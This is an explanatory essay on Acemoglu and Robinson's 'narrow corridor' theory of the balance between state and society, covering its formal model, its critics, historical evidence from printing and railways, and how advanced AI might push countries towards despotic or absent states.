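# How advanced AI could reshape the state and the conditions for stable liberal order

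## What do "liberal order" and the "narrow corridor" mean?

A liberal order combines the rule of law, individual rights, limited government and rulers the people can remove. Most states in history have not had one. In *The Narrow Corridor* (2019), the economist Daron Acemoglu and the political scientist James Robinson argued that a country keeps such an order only while its government and the people organised outside government are roughly equal in power. Writers on artificial intelligence (AI) have since borrowed the theory, because AI could strengthen either side.

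*AGI, Governments, and Free Societies* (Bullock, Hammond and Krier, 2025) lists the institutions that free societies share. The first are the rule of law and an independent judiciary, which mean that the same law applies to ministers and ordinary citizens, and that judges do not owe their jobs to ministers. The list also includes the separation of powers, which lets the legislature, executive and courts block one another, as well as individual rights, competitive markets with secure property, free expression and a free press. Elections are not listed separately, but the paper soon relies on them when it argues that voters can remove a government that performs badly, while most authoritarian leaders stay in power regardless. Liberal order and democracy overlap but are not the same, since an elected majority can damage a liberal order by, for example, jailing newspaper editors.

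Courts and enumerated rights are features of a restrained state, but listing them does not explain what restrains the state or why its institutions last. Plenty of dictatorships have had a constitution, a parliament and a supreme court. In an interview for MIT News' *The permanent struggle for liberty*, Acemoglu traced liberty to people who mobilise, defend themselves and set limits on their rulers, not to "clever institutional design". Liberal Currents' review *A Fraught and Narrow Corridor for Liberty* endorses this view.

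### The corridor and the four Leviathans

Acemoglu and Robinson's account uses two quantities, state capacity and society's power. State capacity is a government's ability to tax, police, adjudicate, provide services and otherwise carry out its decisions across its territory. Society's power is the ability of people outside government to organise, act together and hold the state to account, for example through unions, newspapers or mass protests. Neither is a matter of size. A tax ministry with 50,000 employees who cannot collect the tax adds little to state capacity, and ten million people who are afraid to talk to one another have little power.

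Acemoglu and Robinson's theory of liberty requires a strong state because of how they define liberty. Following John Locke, they start from people being "free from violence, intimidation, and other demeaning acts", and a clan elder or an armed gang can intimidate people as well as a policeman can. Where no state protects people from each other, they often keep the peace through custom, which may determine whom a woman marries or who may leave the village. Acemoglu and Robinson call this the cage of norms. A state can free people from these restrictions, but its officials can then become the new source of violence.

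The corridor can be drawn on a chart with society's power on the horizontal axis and the state's power on the vertical axis. It is a diagonal band that runs from near the bottom left, where both are weak, to the top right, where both are strong. Liberty can last inside the band. Acemoglu and Robinson name the regions of the chart after Leviathan, the biblical monster that Thomas Hobbes used as an image of the sovereign state in 1651.

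The despotic Leviathan, a state that dominates society, lies above the band. China is the usual example. Acemoglu describes "2,500 years of state despotism" there, and thinks that such a state becomes harder to change the longer it lasts, because it weakens the people who might have opposed it.

Below the band is the absent Leviathan, a state too weak to govern. Afghanistan serves as the weak state in the second part of the Foundation for American Innovation's *AI and Leviathan* (2023), a series of essays by Samuel Hammond, the think tank's senior economist. Insurgents could escape into the hills, clan networks got in the way of the rule of law, and the Taliban found an opening as the provider of order of last resort. (The Taliban have ruled harshly enough since they took Kabul in 2021 that the label fits the decades before better than the present.)

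The shackled Leviathan, a strong state that society keeps in check, lies inside the corridor. Hammond contrasts Switzerland with Afghanistan, a useful comparison because both have mountains and strong local loyalties. Switzerland's 26 cantons run many of their own affairs, yet the country regularly ranks first on indices of freedom and human development. The comparison challenges the idea that liberty means a weak central government, because power is scattered in both countries but people live very differently in them.

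Acemoglu and Robinson add a fourth type, the paper Leviathan, with Argentina among their examples. It sits low on both axes because it has the ministries, uniforms and rubber stamps of a modern state but can get little done, and its citizens cannot hold it to account.

A country has to keep working to hold a good position on the chart. Acemoglu and Robinson describe a race in which state and society each grow stronger in response to the other. They call it the Red Queen effect, after the character in Lewis Carroll's *Through the Looking-Glass* who tells Alice that she must keep running just to stay where she is. A government that builds a working tax office, for instance, soon faces taxpayers who form associations and demand to see the accounts, and it has to become more competent to satisfy them. The Liberal Currents reviewer describes two ways this race goes wrong. Officials may gain power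 faster than citizens learn to watch them. Or the state may fall short of what citizens expect, so they grant it less money and authority, which makes it perform worse and confirms their low opinion.

Bullock and colleagues argue that the corridor is narrow partly because both state and society keep trying to expand. The right balance also differs with a country's history and culture, so reformers cannot simply import another country's institutions. The reason that matters most for AI is that a new technology can shift the balance from outside, without anyone having planned it. Bullock and colleagues call a free society a "meta-stable" equilibrium, meaning that it survives small shocks but may not survive a large one.

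### Legibility and transaction costs

Technology affects the corridor largely by changing how hard it is for a state to know what people are doing and for people to make and enforce agreements.

Legibility, a term from the political scientist and anthropologist James C. Scott, is how far a state can see, record and measure what its people do. A plumber who takes cash is barely legible to the tax office, but if the customers pay by card, every job leaves a record. The tax law is the same either way, but a plumber paid in cash can almost choose whether to pay the tax. Birth registers and company accounts create records on a larger scale. Governments need such records because, as Bullock and colleagues put it, they can regulate only what they can measure. Secret police need legibility to find their targets, just as a pensions office needs it to pay the right people.

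Transaction costs are the time, money and effort spent on finding partners, bargaining, and monitoring and enforcing agreements. Suppose twenty households share a private road with potholes, and each would pay a twentieth of the repair bill. Someone still has to get quotes, collect signatures, negotiate with a neighbour who claims never to drive, and check the work. If this takes more time, money and effort than the repair is worth to them, the potholes stay, or the households hand the road to a council that can tax everyone.

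The economist Ronald Coase argued that companies hire staff when outside contractors would be too much trouble to find and supervise. Hammond applies this idea to governments. Polluters and their neighbours could in principle negotiate a price for dirty air, but a tax is easier to administer. So if AI made searching, bargaining and checking nearly effortless, some of what governments now do would lose its justification, and private groups could take it over. But monitoring is a transaction cost too, and easier monitoring would let governments supervise far more than they can today. Coase's theory does not establish which effect is larger.

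### AGI, and what AI can do in late 2026

Artificial general intelligence, or AGI, is AI that matches or exceeds skilled people at nearly all cognitive tasks. Because the term is loose, Bullock and colleagues borrow a scale from the computer scientist Meredith Ringel Morris and colleagues, who rank AI by how well it performs and by how wide a range of tasks it covers. The levels run from no AI through emerging, competent, expert and virtuoso to superhuman. "Expert AGI", the level the three authors have in mind, means a system that reaches or passes the 90th percentile of skilled adults in many different kinds of mental work. The comparison is with people who already have the skill, so in tax law an Expert AGI would have to do at least as well as nine in ten tax lawyers. (In their introduction they write of matching humans on "all decision making tasks", which is a stricter test.)

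Models were far weaker when they wrote. As a sign of early promise, they cited Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which had solved 49% of the problems in SWE-bench Verified, a test of real software repairs, and they advised governments to prepare for near-AGI capabilities within a decade. AI agents, which carry out multi-step tasks with tools such as a browser or a code editor, have improved greatly since then. The nonprofit METR measures their time horizon, which is the length of task, based on how long it takes a skilled human, that an agent completes half the time. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* puts OpenAI's GPT-5, added in August 2025, at about 2 hours and 17 minutes. When METR added an early version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview in May 2026, it warned that its tasks could not reliably measure horizons above 16 hours. METR's original chart showed the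 horizon doubling every four months, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), and an update in November 2026, with much longer tasks, found some capabilities still growing exponentially. METR's own account of the update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), adds that the capabilities that matter for AI research are getting harder to measure.

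A time horizon describes how hard a task is, not how long an agent can run unattended. METR explains that the human in the comparison resembles a new hire or a freelancer with little knowledge of the project, and that the tasks come mainly from software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. Models have done less well on work that calls for judgment. METR asked models to design new AI evaluations, and its staff judged none of them useful, according to Newsroom America, though newer models had climbed from "clearly below the bar" to "borderline above the bar" within a year. Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, gave six models real tasks from the research group Epoch AI, and none met the group's standard for an employee. So the best systems are strongest on well-specified work with checkable answers and do not yet have the breadth that "Expert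 AGI" requires. If the exponential trend holds, this assessment could soon be out of date.

A system that met the definition would still not raise state capacity by itself. Bullock and colleagues cite a field study of a government that used a model to detect fraudulent firms. Inspectors confirmed that the firms it flagged did not exist, but the tax department acted late and inconsistently because it had no clear procedure for following up.

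### Two ways out of the corridor

The two texts that apply the corridor theory to AI most directly are not independent, because Hammond worked on both. *AI and Leviathan* began to appear in August 2023. Hammond co-wrote the longer academic treatment, from 2025, with Justin Bullock of Texas A&M University and the AI policy researcher Seb Krier.

Hammond's first essay begins by imagining that cheap glasses go on sale that let people see through walls and clothing. People could get used to being seen, line their houses and underwear with lead, or ban the glasses and set up an authority with the power to inspect everyone's glasses. A general promise not to look would not hold, because each person gains from having the glasses whatever the others do. Hammond thinks AI can already do something close to this. It can identify people by their gait and work out what someone is typing from the sound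 of the keys.

This is why Hammond sees liberal democracy on a "knife edge". On one side is an AI Leviathan, a state that keeps order through pervasive AI surveillance and enforcement. On the other, the state breaks down, and new organisations built around AI provide security and privacy to those who accept their terms. Bullock and colleagues describe the same two risks in Acemoglu and Robinson's terms. AI in the hands of officials could push a society towards the despotic Leviathan, while the same capabilities in everyone else's hands could push it towards the absent one. They do not say which exit from the corridor is more likely, and hold that the outcome depends on who uses the technology and how.

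Hammond's second essay is less neutral. Hammond expects liberal governments to weaken relative to the rest of society, because constitutional rights restrain governments more than they restrain companies and AI spreads much faster through the private sector. But a government that sees AI as a threat to its sovereignty will be tempted to clamp down "in a totalitarian fashion". If that is right, a country could first drift towards the absent Leviathan and then end up under the despotic one.

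## How does the corridor theory explain free states, and does it hold up?

The corridor theory's implications for AI depend on whether a country that loses the balance between state and society recovers it or drifts further away. *The Narrow Corridor* argues this point mainly through historical stories. *Weak, Despotic, or Inclusive* (Acemoglu and Robinson, 2022) turns the argument into a mathematical model, which produces a corridor with a trap on either side. It is much less certain that real countries behave this way, partly because nobody has measured the power of the state and the power of society well.

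### The model

The model has two players. The elite controls the state and invests in state capacity, for example by surveying property or training tax inspectors. Society is everybody else, and it invests in its own ability to act together. Each player's capacity lies between 0 and 1 and changes over a short period as follows:

$$x_t = x_{t-\Delta} + i^x_t\,\Delta - \delta\Delta \qquad\qquad s_t = s_{t-\Delta} + i^s_t\,\Delta - \delta\Delta$$

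Here $x_t$ is society's capacity at time $t$ and $s_t$ is the state's, while $x_{t-\Delta}$ and $s_{t-\Delta}$ are their levels one period earlier. $\Delta$ is the length of the period, $i^x_t$ and $i^s_t$ are the rates at which society and the state invest (never below zero), and $\delta$ is the rate at which capacity decays. Because of decay, both sides must keep investing just to maintain their capacity. A tax register goes out of date unless officials keep updating it, and a union that stops recruiting shrinks as its members retire.

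The two sides then compete over who sets policy and takes the country's income. This contest stands for anything from an election or a strike to a civil war. The elite wins if

$$s_t \ge x_t + \sigma_t$$

where $\sigma_t$ is luck, a random number as likely to favour one side as the other. If $H(z)$ is the probability that luck comes out at or below $z$, the elite wins with probability $H(s_t - x_t)$ and society with probability $H(x_t - s_t)$, so only the gap between them matters. The winner takes everything. In the basic version total income is fixed at 1, so a growing economy cannot be what drives the results.

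Capacity costs more to build from a low base. Per unit of time, society's cost of investing is

$$\tilde{C}_x(i^x_t, x_{t-\Delta}) = \begin{cases} c_x(i^x_t) & \text{if } x_{t-\Delta} > \gamma_x \\ c_x(i^x_t) + (\gamma_x - x_{t-\Delta})\,i^x_t & \text{if } x_{t-\Delta} \le \gamma_x \end{cases}$$

where $c_x$ is the ordinary cost, which rises with the amount invested, and $\gamma_x$ is a threshold. Below the threshold society pays a surcharge on every unit it invests, and the surcharge grows the further below it is. The elite's cost function has the same form, with $c_s$ and $\gamma_s$ in place of $c_x$ and $\gamma_x$. Economists call this increasing returns. Acemoglu and Robinson's example is the British excise, for which the government had to train, pay, monitor and station collectors throughout the country before the tax worked well. With that machinery in place, further fiscal capacity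 came more cheaply. They think that protest movements have similar start-up costs.

In the basic version, each player lives for one short period and ignores the future. Society and the elite each choose how much to invest to maximise their own chance of winning minus their costs. Each side therefore invests until another unit of capacity would cost more than it adds to the chance of winning. Another unit adds $h(x_t - s_t)$, where $h$ is the slope of $H$ (its probability density). Acemoglu and Robinson assume that $h$ is highest when the two sides are level and falls as the gap widens, by the same amount whichever side is ahead. Similarly, bringing on a better striker with ten minutes to play helps a football team a lot if the score is level, but hardly at all if the team is five goals ahead or behind.

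As the period $\Delta$ shrinks towards zero, these choices give two equations for how the capacities move:

$$\dot{x} = \max\{(c'_x)^{-1}\big(h(x-s) - \max\{\gamma_x - x,\,0\}\big),\ 0\} - \delta$$

$$\dot{s} = \max\{(c'_s)^{-1}\big(h(s-x) - \max\{\gamma_s - s,\,0\}\big),\ 0\} - \delta$$

The dots mark rates of change. $c'_x$ is society's marginal cost, the cost of investing slightly more, and its inverse $(c'_x)^{-1}$ gives the amount of investment that a given gain justifies. Each side takes what extra capacity would add to its chance of winning, subtracts the surcharge if it is below the threshold, invests the amount the remainder justifies, and loses $\delta$ to decay.

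### Why there are three outcomes

If the state and society start close together, $h$ is large, so both invest more than they lose to decay, and both grow. If they stay close, they keep growing until both reach 1. Acemoglu and Robinson call the result an inclusive state, which is the book's shackled Leviathan.

If the state starts far ahead, more capacity would barely improve society's chances of winning a contest, so society does not invest enough to replace what decays. Once its capacity falls below the threshold, the surcharge makes rebuilding even more costly, and its capacity drops to zero. The elite then has less reason to invest too, because it would win most contests anyway. State capacity settles at the level $s^*$ where $h(s^*) = c'_s(\delta)$, at which the elite invests just enough to replace what decays. This level is above $\gamma_s$ but below 1. In the weak state the positions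 are reversed, with a fairly well-organised society and no state capacity.

Contest theorists call this the discouragement effect. Acemoglu and Robinson credit it to Christopher Harris and John Vickers in *The Emergence of Weak, Despotic and Inclusive States* (2017), an earlier version of the article. It explains the model's most surprising result, that the free country ends up with a more capable state than the despotism. The political scientists Samuel Huntington and Francis Fukuyama had argued for building a strong state first and introducing democracy later. In the model, however, a state that gets too far ahead of society no longer faces the opposition that would have pushed it to become stronger.

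All this depends on the players being short-sighted. Acemoglu and Robinson also solved a version in which the players care about the future. Impatient players still end up in one of the three outcomes, but if both sides are patient enough, only the inclusive state survives, whatever the starting point. This is presumably because a weak side that looks far enough ahead will keep rebuilding its strength even while it is losing. Acemoglu and Robinson think impatience is realistic because ruling families die out, lose wars or lose their states. That describes early modern Europe fairly well, but it is a worse fit for a ruling party that plans decades ahead.

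### The same shock can free one country and ruin another

The theory's most important result for AI is that a shock's effect depends on how powerful the state already is relative to society. Acemoglu and Robinson call such effects conditional. A war or an invention that strengthens the state can move a country with a weak state into the corridor, but it can push a country already in the corridor out of it by making the state too strong for society to control.

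An example with made-up numbers shows how this works. Let $h(z) = 1 - |z|$, so that extra capacity is worth 1 when the sides are level and nothing when the gap is as wide as it can be. Let the marginal cost of investing be $0.5 + i$ for both sides, the rate of decay 0.1 and both thresholds 0.3. Each side then invests 0.5, minus the gap between the two sides, minus its own shortfall below 0.3, or nothing if that comes out negative. Its capacity changes by that amount less 0.1. (The sharp peak of this $h$ and the identical costs break two of the article's technical assumptions, but the three outcomes still appear.)

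Two hypothetical countries have equally strong societies, at 0.30. Country A has almost no state, with a capacity of 0.05, and Country B has a fairly capable one, at 0.60. A new technology then adds 0.20 to state capacity in both.

| Made-up case | Society's power | State capacity | Society's rate of change | State's rate of change | Where the country ends up |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A without the technology | 0.30 | 0.05 | +0.15 | −0.10 | Weak: society 0.4, state 0 |
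| A with the technology | 0.30 | 0.25 | +0.35 | +0.30 | Inclusive: both 1 |
| B without the technology | 0.30 | 0.60 | +0.10 | +0.10 | Inclusive: both 1 |
| B with the technology | 0.30 | 0.80 | −0.10 | −0.10 | Despotic: society 0, state 0.4 |

The technology rescues Country A. In Country B, it raises state capacity to 0.80 at first, but capacity eventually falls to 0.40, which is lower than before the technology arrived and less than half of what it would have reached without the technology. The elite has little reason to regret this, because with these numbers it wins the contest 82% of the time in the despotic outcome, compared with 50% in the inclusive one.

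A technology that only adds to state capacity cannot move a country that has already reached the top corner, where both capacities are 1, because the model caps capacity at 1. To push such a country out, something would have to cut society's power (by more than 0.4, in the example) or make organising much harder. Taken literally, the model implies that AI's effect on the most secure democracies depends on how it changes people's ability to organise. The basic model does not cover a technology that raises the cap for the state alone.

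Acemoglu and Robinson make three testable predictions. State capacity should end up highest where state and society started in rough balance, rather than where the state started strongest. The longer a country has been despotic or weak, the harder it should be for it to become inclusive, which is why they doubt that China will move smoothly to democracy as it grows richer. And if the same shock favors the state in two countries with equally strong societies, the one whose state was already stronger should be more likely to turn despotic, as Country B did.

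### Prussia, Switzerland and Montenegro

Acemoglu and Robinson's main historical evidence is a comparison of Switzerland, Montenegro and Brandenburg, which merged with Prussia in 1618. They use a "most similar" design, a method that goes back to John Stuart Mill. The researcher picks cases that are alike in most ways but turned out differently, because whatever the cases share cannot by itself explain the difference. The Swiss cantons and Brandenburg both belonged to the Holy Roman Empire and had feudal lords and representative assemblies. Switzerland and Montenegro were both mountainous herding societies with clans and feuds. Acemoglu and Robinson argue that the main difference around 1600 was how much of a state each place already had. Montenegro had none, the Swiss had a loose one, and Brandenburg's was more centralised.

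In 1291, men from Uri, Schwyz and Unterwalden swore to defend one another, settle disputes and accept no judge who had bought the office or came from outside. The pact undercut the Habsburg dukes of Austria, whose forces lost to the Swiss at Morgarten in 1315 and at Sempach in 1386. More cantons joined, and after 1415 their delegates met regularly. The threat of war gave independent-minded communities a reason to build a common state while keeping their own assemblies.

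War had a different effect in Prussia. Brandenburg may have lost half its population in the Thirty Years' War, and its ruler, the Elector Frederick William, wanted a much better army. In 1653 he persuaded the Estates, the assemblies that approved taxes, to grant him 530,000 thalers over six years. He also won the right to collect the money himself, in exchange for exempting the nobility from tax. That gave him the beginnings of a bureaucracy. He then taxed without the Estates' agreement, took away their militias and had leading opponents arrested or intimidated. By 1659 the Estates dealt only with local matters.

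Montenegro fought the Ottomans continually but did not build a state. When Prince Danilo tried to raise taxes in 1853, three clans declared themselves independent, and a member of one of them assassinated him in 1860.

These histories fit the model well, since war pushed each country towards a stronger state, with completely different results. They also show that a country with mountains, herding and feuds can still develop a state. But the comparison cannot show that the state's initial strength made the difference, because the three countries differed in other ways too. The 2017 version of the article mentions that feudalism was especially harsh in Prussia, that Swiss peasants were freer, and that Switzerland had independent cities such as Basel and Zürich. Nor did anyone measure state capacity in 1600. Acemoglu and Robinson already knew how Prussia had developed when they judged it "plausible"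 that it started in or near the corridor.

Acemoglu and Robinson have even weaker evidence that the inclusive state ended up more capable. They estimate that tax revenue in 1860 was about 10% of national income in Switzerland and 5% in Prussia. The Prussian figure is a published estimate, but the Swiss one is close to a guess. Swiss federal taxes were only about 1.8% of national income, and Acemoglu and Robinson could not find historical figures for the cantons. They inferred that cantonal taxes were large because local income taxes were more than eleven times the federal level in 1965 and five times in 2018. The article does not state whether the Prussian figure includes local taxes. If it excludes them, the difference could be much smaller.

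### Can anyone measure the corridor?

A better test would need figures for state capacity and society's power in many countries over long periods, but *The Narrow Corridor* doesn't plot any country's path. Part of the difficulty is defining state capacity. The Niskanen Center, which ties the term to a specific list of government tasks, notes that Acemoglu and Robinson use it more loosely. Revana Sharfuddin, who reviewed the book in Catalyst's *Book Review*, complained that their earlier research had used a different measure of state capacity each time, including the number of post offices in one study of the United States.

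In *Mapping the Narrow Corridor with Large Language Models*, Songhori (2026) tried to fill the gap by having language models estimate the numbers, at a total cost of about $15. Four models (Gemini 2.5 Pro, Claude Opus 4.8, GPT-5.5 and Qwen 2.5 72B) scored twelve countries decade by decade. For each decade, a model first listed the events and trends that had strengthened or weakened the state or society. It then scored each of the two from 0 to 10 against a fixed rubric, with its scores for earlier decades in view.

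The models placed most countries where the book would. They rated China and Iran as having strong states and weak societies, kept Britain in the corridor throughout, and showed Chile leaving it with the 1973 coup and returning after 1990. The exception was Zambia, which Songhori had expected to be a paper Leviathan but the models placed in the corridor because of its multiparty elections since 1991.

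Songhori then compared Claude's scores with those of Varieties of Democracy (V-Dem), a project in which panels of experts rate countries. The comparison uses rank correlations, where 1 means that two series have the same rank order and 0 means that they are unrelated. Correlating the levels is a lenient test, because two series that both climb for two centuries will correlate even if they move differently in almost every decade. Correlating the changes from one decade to the next (first differences) is stricter.

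| Country | Society, levels | Society, changes | State, levels | State, changes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| China | 0.89 | 0.66 | 0.74 | 0.24 |
| France | 0.87 | 0.40 | 0.20 | 0.04 |
| Chile | 0.74 | 0.17 | 0.18 | 0.42 |
| United Kingdom | 0.70 | 0.21 | 0.13 | 0.07 |
| Iran | 0.45 | 0.60 | 0.42 | 0.13 |
| United States | −0.10 | 0.26 | 0.84 | 0.15 |

Across all twelve countries the median correlation for society is 0.51 in levels and 0.33 in changes. For the state it drops from about 0.4 to 0.14. (The negative American figure means little, because V-Dem rates civil society there as high and nearly constant, which leaves almost nothing to correlate.)

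The poor result for the state may come from the measure used for comparison. Songhori used V-Dem's measure of how much territory a government controls, which is close to its maximum for nearly any settled country. It puts Iran in the 1880s near the top, while the models rated Iran as a weak state that had barely begun to build an administration. The models' ratings are closer to what Acemoglu and Robinson mean by capacity, but the chart's vertical axis is still left without any outside check.

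Even the agreement about society is hard to interpret. As Songhori acknowledges, the models were almost certainly trained on V-Dem's data, so they may have reproduced the experts' ratings instead of assessing the history independently. The match with the book has the same problem. Songhori's scoring prompt names *The Narrow Corridor*, and when Claude listed events for Britain in the 1830s, it noted that Acemoglu and Robinson treat the period as a case of movement within the corridor. Scores can't test the book's conclusions if the model used those conclusions to produce them. Agreement among the four models doesn't help much either, since their training data overlapped. The scores are an easy way to illustrate the theory, and perhaps to find countries that deserve a historian's attention, but they are very weak evidence that it is true.

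Conventional statistical studies support parts of the theory but don't test all of it. *Democracy and State Capacity* (Bäck and Hadenius, 2008) found a J-shaped relationship between democracy and administrative capacity. More democracy goes with less capacity in very authoritarian countries, makes no difference in the middle, and goes with much more capacity in the most democratic countries. This resembles the model's ranking, which puts inclusive states at the top and despotisms ahead of weak states, although democracy is only a rough measure of society's power. *The role of civic participation in fostering impartial bureaucracy*, which covers more than 160 countries since the Second World War, found that an active civil society is an important prerequisite for impartial administration. In the other direction, a V-Dem policy brief cites a growing body of research in which administrative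 capacity helps stabilise democracies. These findings make it more believable that state and society can strengthen each other, but none of them establishes the claim that matters most here, that a country which loses its balance will keep moving away from it.

### Objections to the theory

Some of the theory's sharpest critics are libertarians, who see it as an excuse for bigger government. The economic historian Deirdre McCloskey, in *The statist neo-institutionalism of Acemoglu and Robinson*, accuses the pair of "relentless statism", an enthusiasm for an ever larger state so long as somebody restrains it. Country B is the best answer to this charge. The model favours a stronger state only where society can keep up, and a gain in state power that society doesn't match does lasting damage. Acemoglu and Robinson also admire the New Deal and want the American state to grow, but a reader can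 reject those political judgments and still accept the model.

Pierre Lemieux, in a review for the Cato Institute, argues that the Red Queen race has no end point. If both sides keep growing, the state must eventually have total power over society while society has total power to resist it, which is impossible. This would refute the theory if the two sides were dividing a fixed amount of control. In the model, though, power means ability, and a competent tax office can exist alongside a well-organised public. The race in the model does end, but only because Acemoglu and Robinson cap each side's power at 1. They do not explain what would keep a real state from growing past that point.

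Lemieux also points out that the book itself describes a "zero-sum" version of the race, in which the state gains what society loses, as in Weimar Germany and in Chile under Salvador Allende. The formal model has trouble explaining such cases because nothing inside it turns healthy competition into zero-sum competition. Only a large outside shock can move a country out of the inclusive outcome. The model may well understate the risk to established democracies as a result.

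Lemieux also objects that a powerful society need not contain free individuals. He borrows a thought experiment from the philosopher Robert Nozick, in which a master lets 100 slaves decide everything about their lives by vote. Each then controls 1% of every slave's life, including 1% of his own. Acemoglu and Robinson can reply that their definition of liberty rules out intimidation by neighbours as well as by officials. The book does define liberty this way, but liberty does not appear in the equations. There, the inclusive outcome means only that state and society both have high capacity and each has an even chance of winning everything. The article does not formally model democracy either; it only argues that democracy is most likely to emerge where a capable state has to respond to a capable society.

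This gap gives some force to McCloskey's charge that Acemoglu and Robinson confuse necessary with sufficient conditions. McCloskey (2021), in *Institutions Matter, But Not as Much as Neo-institutionalists Believe*, gives the example of oxygen, which everyone needs to live but which does not explain why a particular person is alive. McCloskey is criticising the claim that good institutions made the modern world rich, but the point also applies to liberty. Switzerland is one of Acemoglu and Robinson's favourite examples, but Catalyst's reviewer objects that Swiss Muslims lack basic rights of religious practice, so balance evidently does not guarantee everyone's freedom.

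The best reply is to concede this and claim only that balance is necessary for liberty. This weaker claim cannot explain why any particular country became free. But the worry about AI requires nothing stronger, because if liberty needs the balance, a technology that destroyed it would end liberty too.

In *Austrians Should Reject North and Acemoglu*, McCloskey (2021) also objects that the theory leaves out ideas. She cites the Soviet constitution of 1936, whose guarantees of free speech and assembly were worthless without people who believed in them and were willing to act on them. This criticism only partly applies to Acemoglu and Robinson, who also put little faith in institutional design. Their article draws on Elisabeth Wood's study of El Salvador's civil war, which found that moral commitment and anger at injustice moved people to act together, and that acting together then changed what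 they believed. In the model, ideas of this kind would make it easier for society to build capacity.

McCloskey's objection is stronger when it draws on Friedrich Hayek, who argued that extensive government control slowly changes people's character until they lose the spirit that kept them free. Acemoglu and Robinson quote the passage and answer that an organised society can offset the danger, but Hayek's worry was that society would lose the will to organise. In the model's terms, a strong state would raise society's cost of organising. If that effect were large enough, society would lose power even when it was as strong as the state, and the inclusive outcome would no longer be stable. In their basic equations, Acemoglu and Robinson rule this out by assuming that society's costs do not depend on how strong the state is.

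The remaining complaint, which Sharfuddin makes in Catalyst, is that "society" is undefined. Lemieux also warns against treating society as something that thinks and acts. The article addresses this problem better than the book does. It defines society's capacity as the ability to solve collective-action problems and achieve common goals. It also cites conditions that the political economist Elinor Ostrom found important and that a researcher could look for, such as whether a group can monitor its members, punish cheats and settle disputes.

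The model treats society as a single player but does not explain how millions of people come to act as one. Sharfuddin observes that one citizen has little to gain from watching the government, while politicians compete for power full-time, so society ought to lose its race with the state. Yet society has sometimes kept up: the historian Charles Tilly found that between 1758 and 1833 British protest shifted from local grievances to national associations and campaigns, partly in response to a growing state. The model assumes citizens will organize like this, but they might fail to. Treating society as a single player also rules out a split into hostile camps, and leaves no separate place for companies, such as the large AI developers, that are outside the state but have interests of their own.

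## Did earlier technologies shift power between state and society?

The corridor model describes what happens after a technology strengthens the state or society, but it cannot predict which of the two a given technology will strengthen. Hammond looks to history for that, and expects widely available AI to unsettle politics at least as much as the printing press did. In the second essay for the Foundation for American Innovation, Hammond calls it a "much greater regime change threat than the internet". Hammond thinks trouble comes when technology changes faster than institutions can adapt, and does not argue that information technology always destabilises governments.

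Researchers have studied the political effects of several earlier technologies, some of them very carefully. The results do not all point the same way.

### Printing

Hammond's main precedent is the English Civil War, which began in 1642 and led to the execution of Charles I in 1649. In the first essay for the Foundation for American Innovation, Hammond argues that print let people see how many of their neighbours disagreed with them, and helped Puritans and other dissenters find each other and organise against the Church. Parliament's legal controls over the press "all but collapsed in 1643", which made organising even easier. In the corridor's terms, printing increased society's power faster than the Crown could respond.

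The dates are a problem for this account, because Johannes Gutenberg was printing in Mainz around 1450, nearly two centuries before the war. Hammond answers that the war came when the output of printed matter was taking off. But *Information Technology and Economic Change* (Dittmar 2011) points out that printing technology hardly changed between 1500 and 1800. It also cites an estimate that English book prices fell by three quarters between 1450 and 1530 and then levelled off. Books had been fairly cheap for a century when the war began, so something other than new technology or falling prices must explain the surge in output.

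The political crisis did at least as much to free the presses as the presses did to cause the crisis. In 1641, during its quarrel with the king, Parliament abolished the Star Chamber, the royal court that had enforced press licensing. In 1643, the year Hammond gives for the collapse of controls, Parliament brought licensing back with the order that John Milton attacked in *Areopagitica*.

The Reformation is a better example for Hammond. Martin Luther's followers were the first to use print on a large scale to build a mass movement, and historians doubt that Protestantism could have spread without it. Dittmar and Seabold collected data on every European city with a press up to 1600 and found that cities whose printers produced more Protestant material also changed their institutions more. Even here, Luther's protest came in 1517, almost seventy years after Gutenberg's invention.

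Bullock and colleagues write that the printing press, together with a growing merchant class, made administrative record-keeping possible and so prepared the way for centralised government. They cite Dittmar's 2011 article for this, but Dittmar measured the growth of cities, not of governments. The 205 cities that had presses by 1500 had grown no faster than others in the century before, but between 1500 and 1600 they grew at least 20 percentage points more than similar cities without presses.

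Printers might have chosen cities with good prospects, so Dittmar also used distance from Mainz. The recipe for the metal type was a trade secret, and most early printers had trained with Gutenberg's circle, so a city near Mainz was more likely to get a press whatever its prospects. This method gives a much larger effect, 78 percentage points, though the estimate is very imprecise. Using distance from Amsterdam, London, Paris, Venice or Wittenberg instead showed no similar effect.

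Dittmar attributes printing's large economic effect to printed manuals that taught merchants arithmetic and bookkeeping. Those skills could help a town resist its prince, but they could equally help the prince collect taxes. Hammond thinks printing first spread dissent and later helped build strong states with impersonal laws. That may be right, but a theory that allows for two centuries of delay and effects in both directions would fit almost any history.

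### Railways and the federal government

The evidence on railways is much better, and it shows a gain for the state. Mastrorocco and Teso (2026), in *State Capacity as an Organizational Problem*, used published staff lists to track the United States federal government from 1817 to 1905. The lists name about 304,000 people, with their jobs and places of work. Excluding the armed forces, the courts, the Post Office and a few smaller groups, the government had 917 employees in 1817, 5,856 in 1859 and 79,835 in 1905.

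Mastrorocco and Teso's explanation is that railways made officials easier to supervise. Before then, Washington could not easily see what a distant official was doing. Inspectors visited each branch of the Land Office, which handled public land on the frontier, about once a year, and fraud was common. Politicians hired people they trusted, often friends, relatives and party loyalists, but there were only so many such people, which limited how far the government could expand. Railways let inspectors travel faster. In 1850 an inspector in a typical customs district needed about 148 hours of travel to visit every office and report to Washington, and the 1890 network would have halved that.

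Railways also made places richer, which gave the government more to tax. To separate the two effects, Mastrorocco and Teso compared counties that had similar railway building and similar gains in access to markets, but different changes in travel time to Washington. For example, Medina and Adams counties in Ohio got no track between 1840 and 1860, and their access to markets improved equally. But railways built elsewhere cut Medina's travel time to the capital by 20% in the 1840s and Adams's by 4%. In the 1850s, Adams's fell more.

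The average fall in travel time to Washington between 1850 and 1870 made a county about 19% more likely to have any federal staff. Faster travel to New York, Chicago and other large cities made no difference, which is good evidence that the link to Washington mattered rather than general prosperity. Mastrorocco and Teso estimate that if travel times had stayed at their 1820 level, about 404 fewer counties would have had federal staff in the early 1900s, a reduction of 24%. That is a big effect, but most of the government's expansion had other causes.

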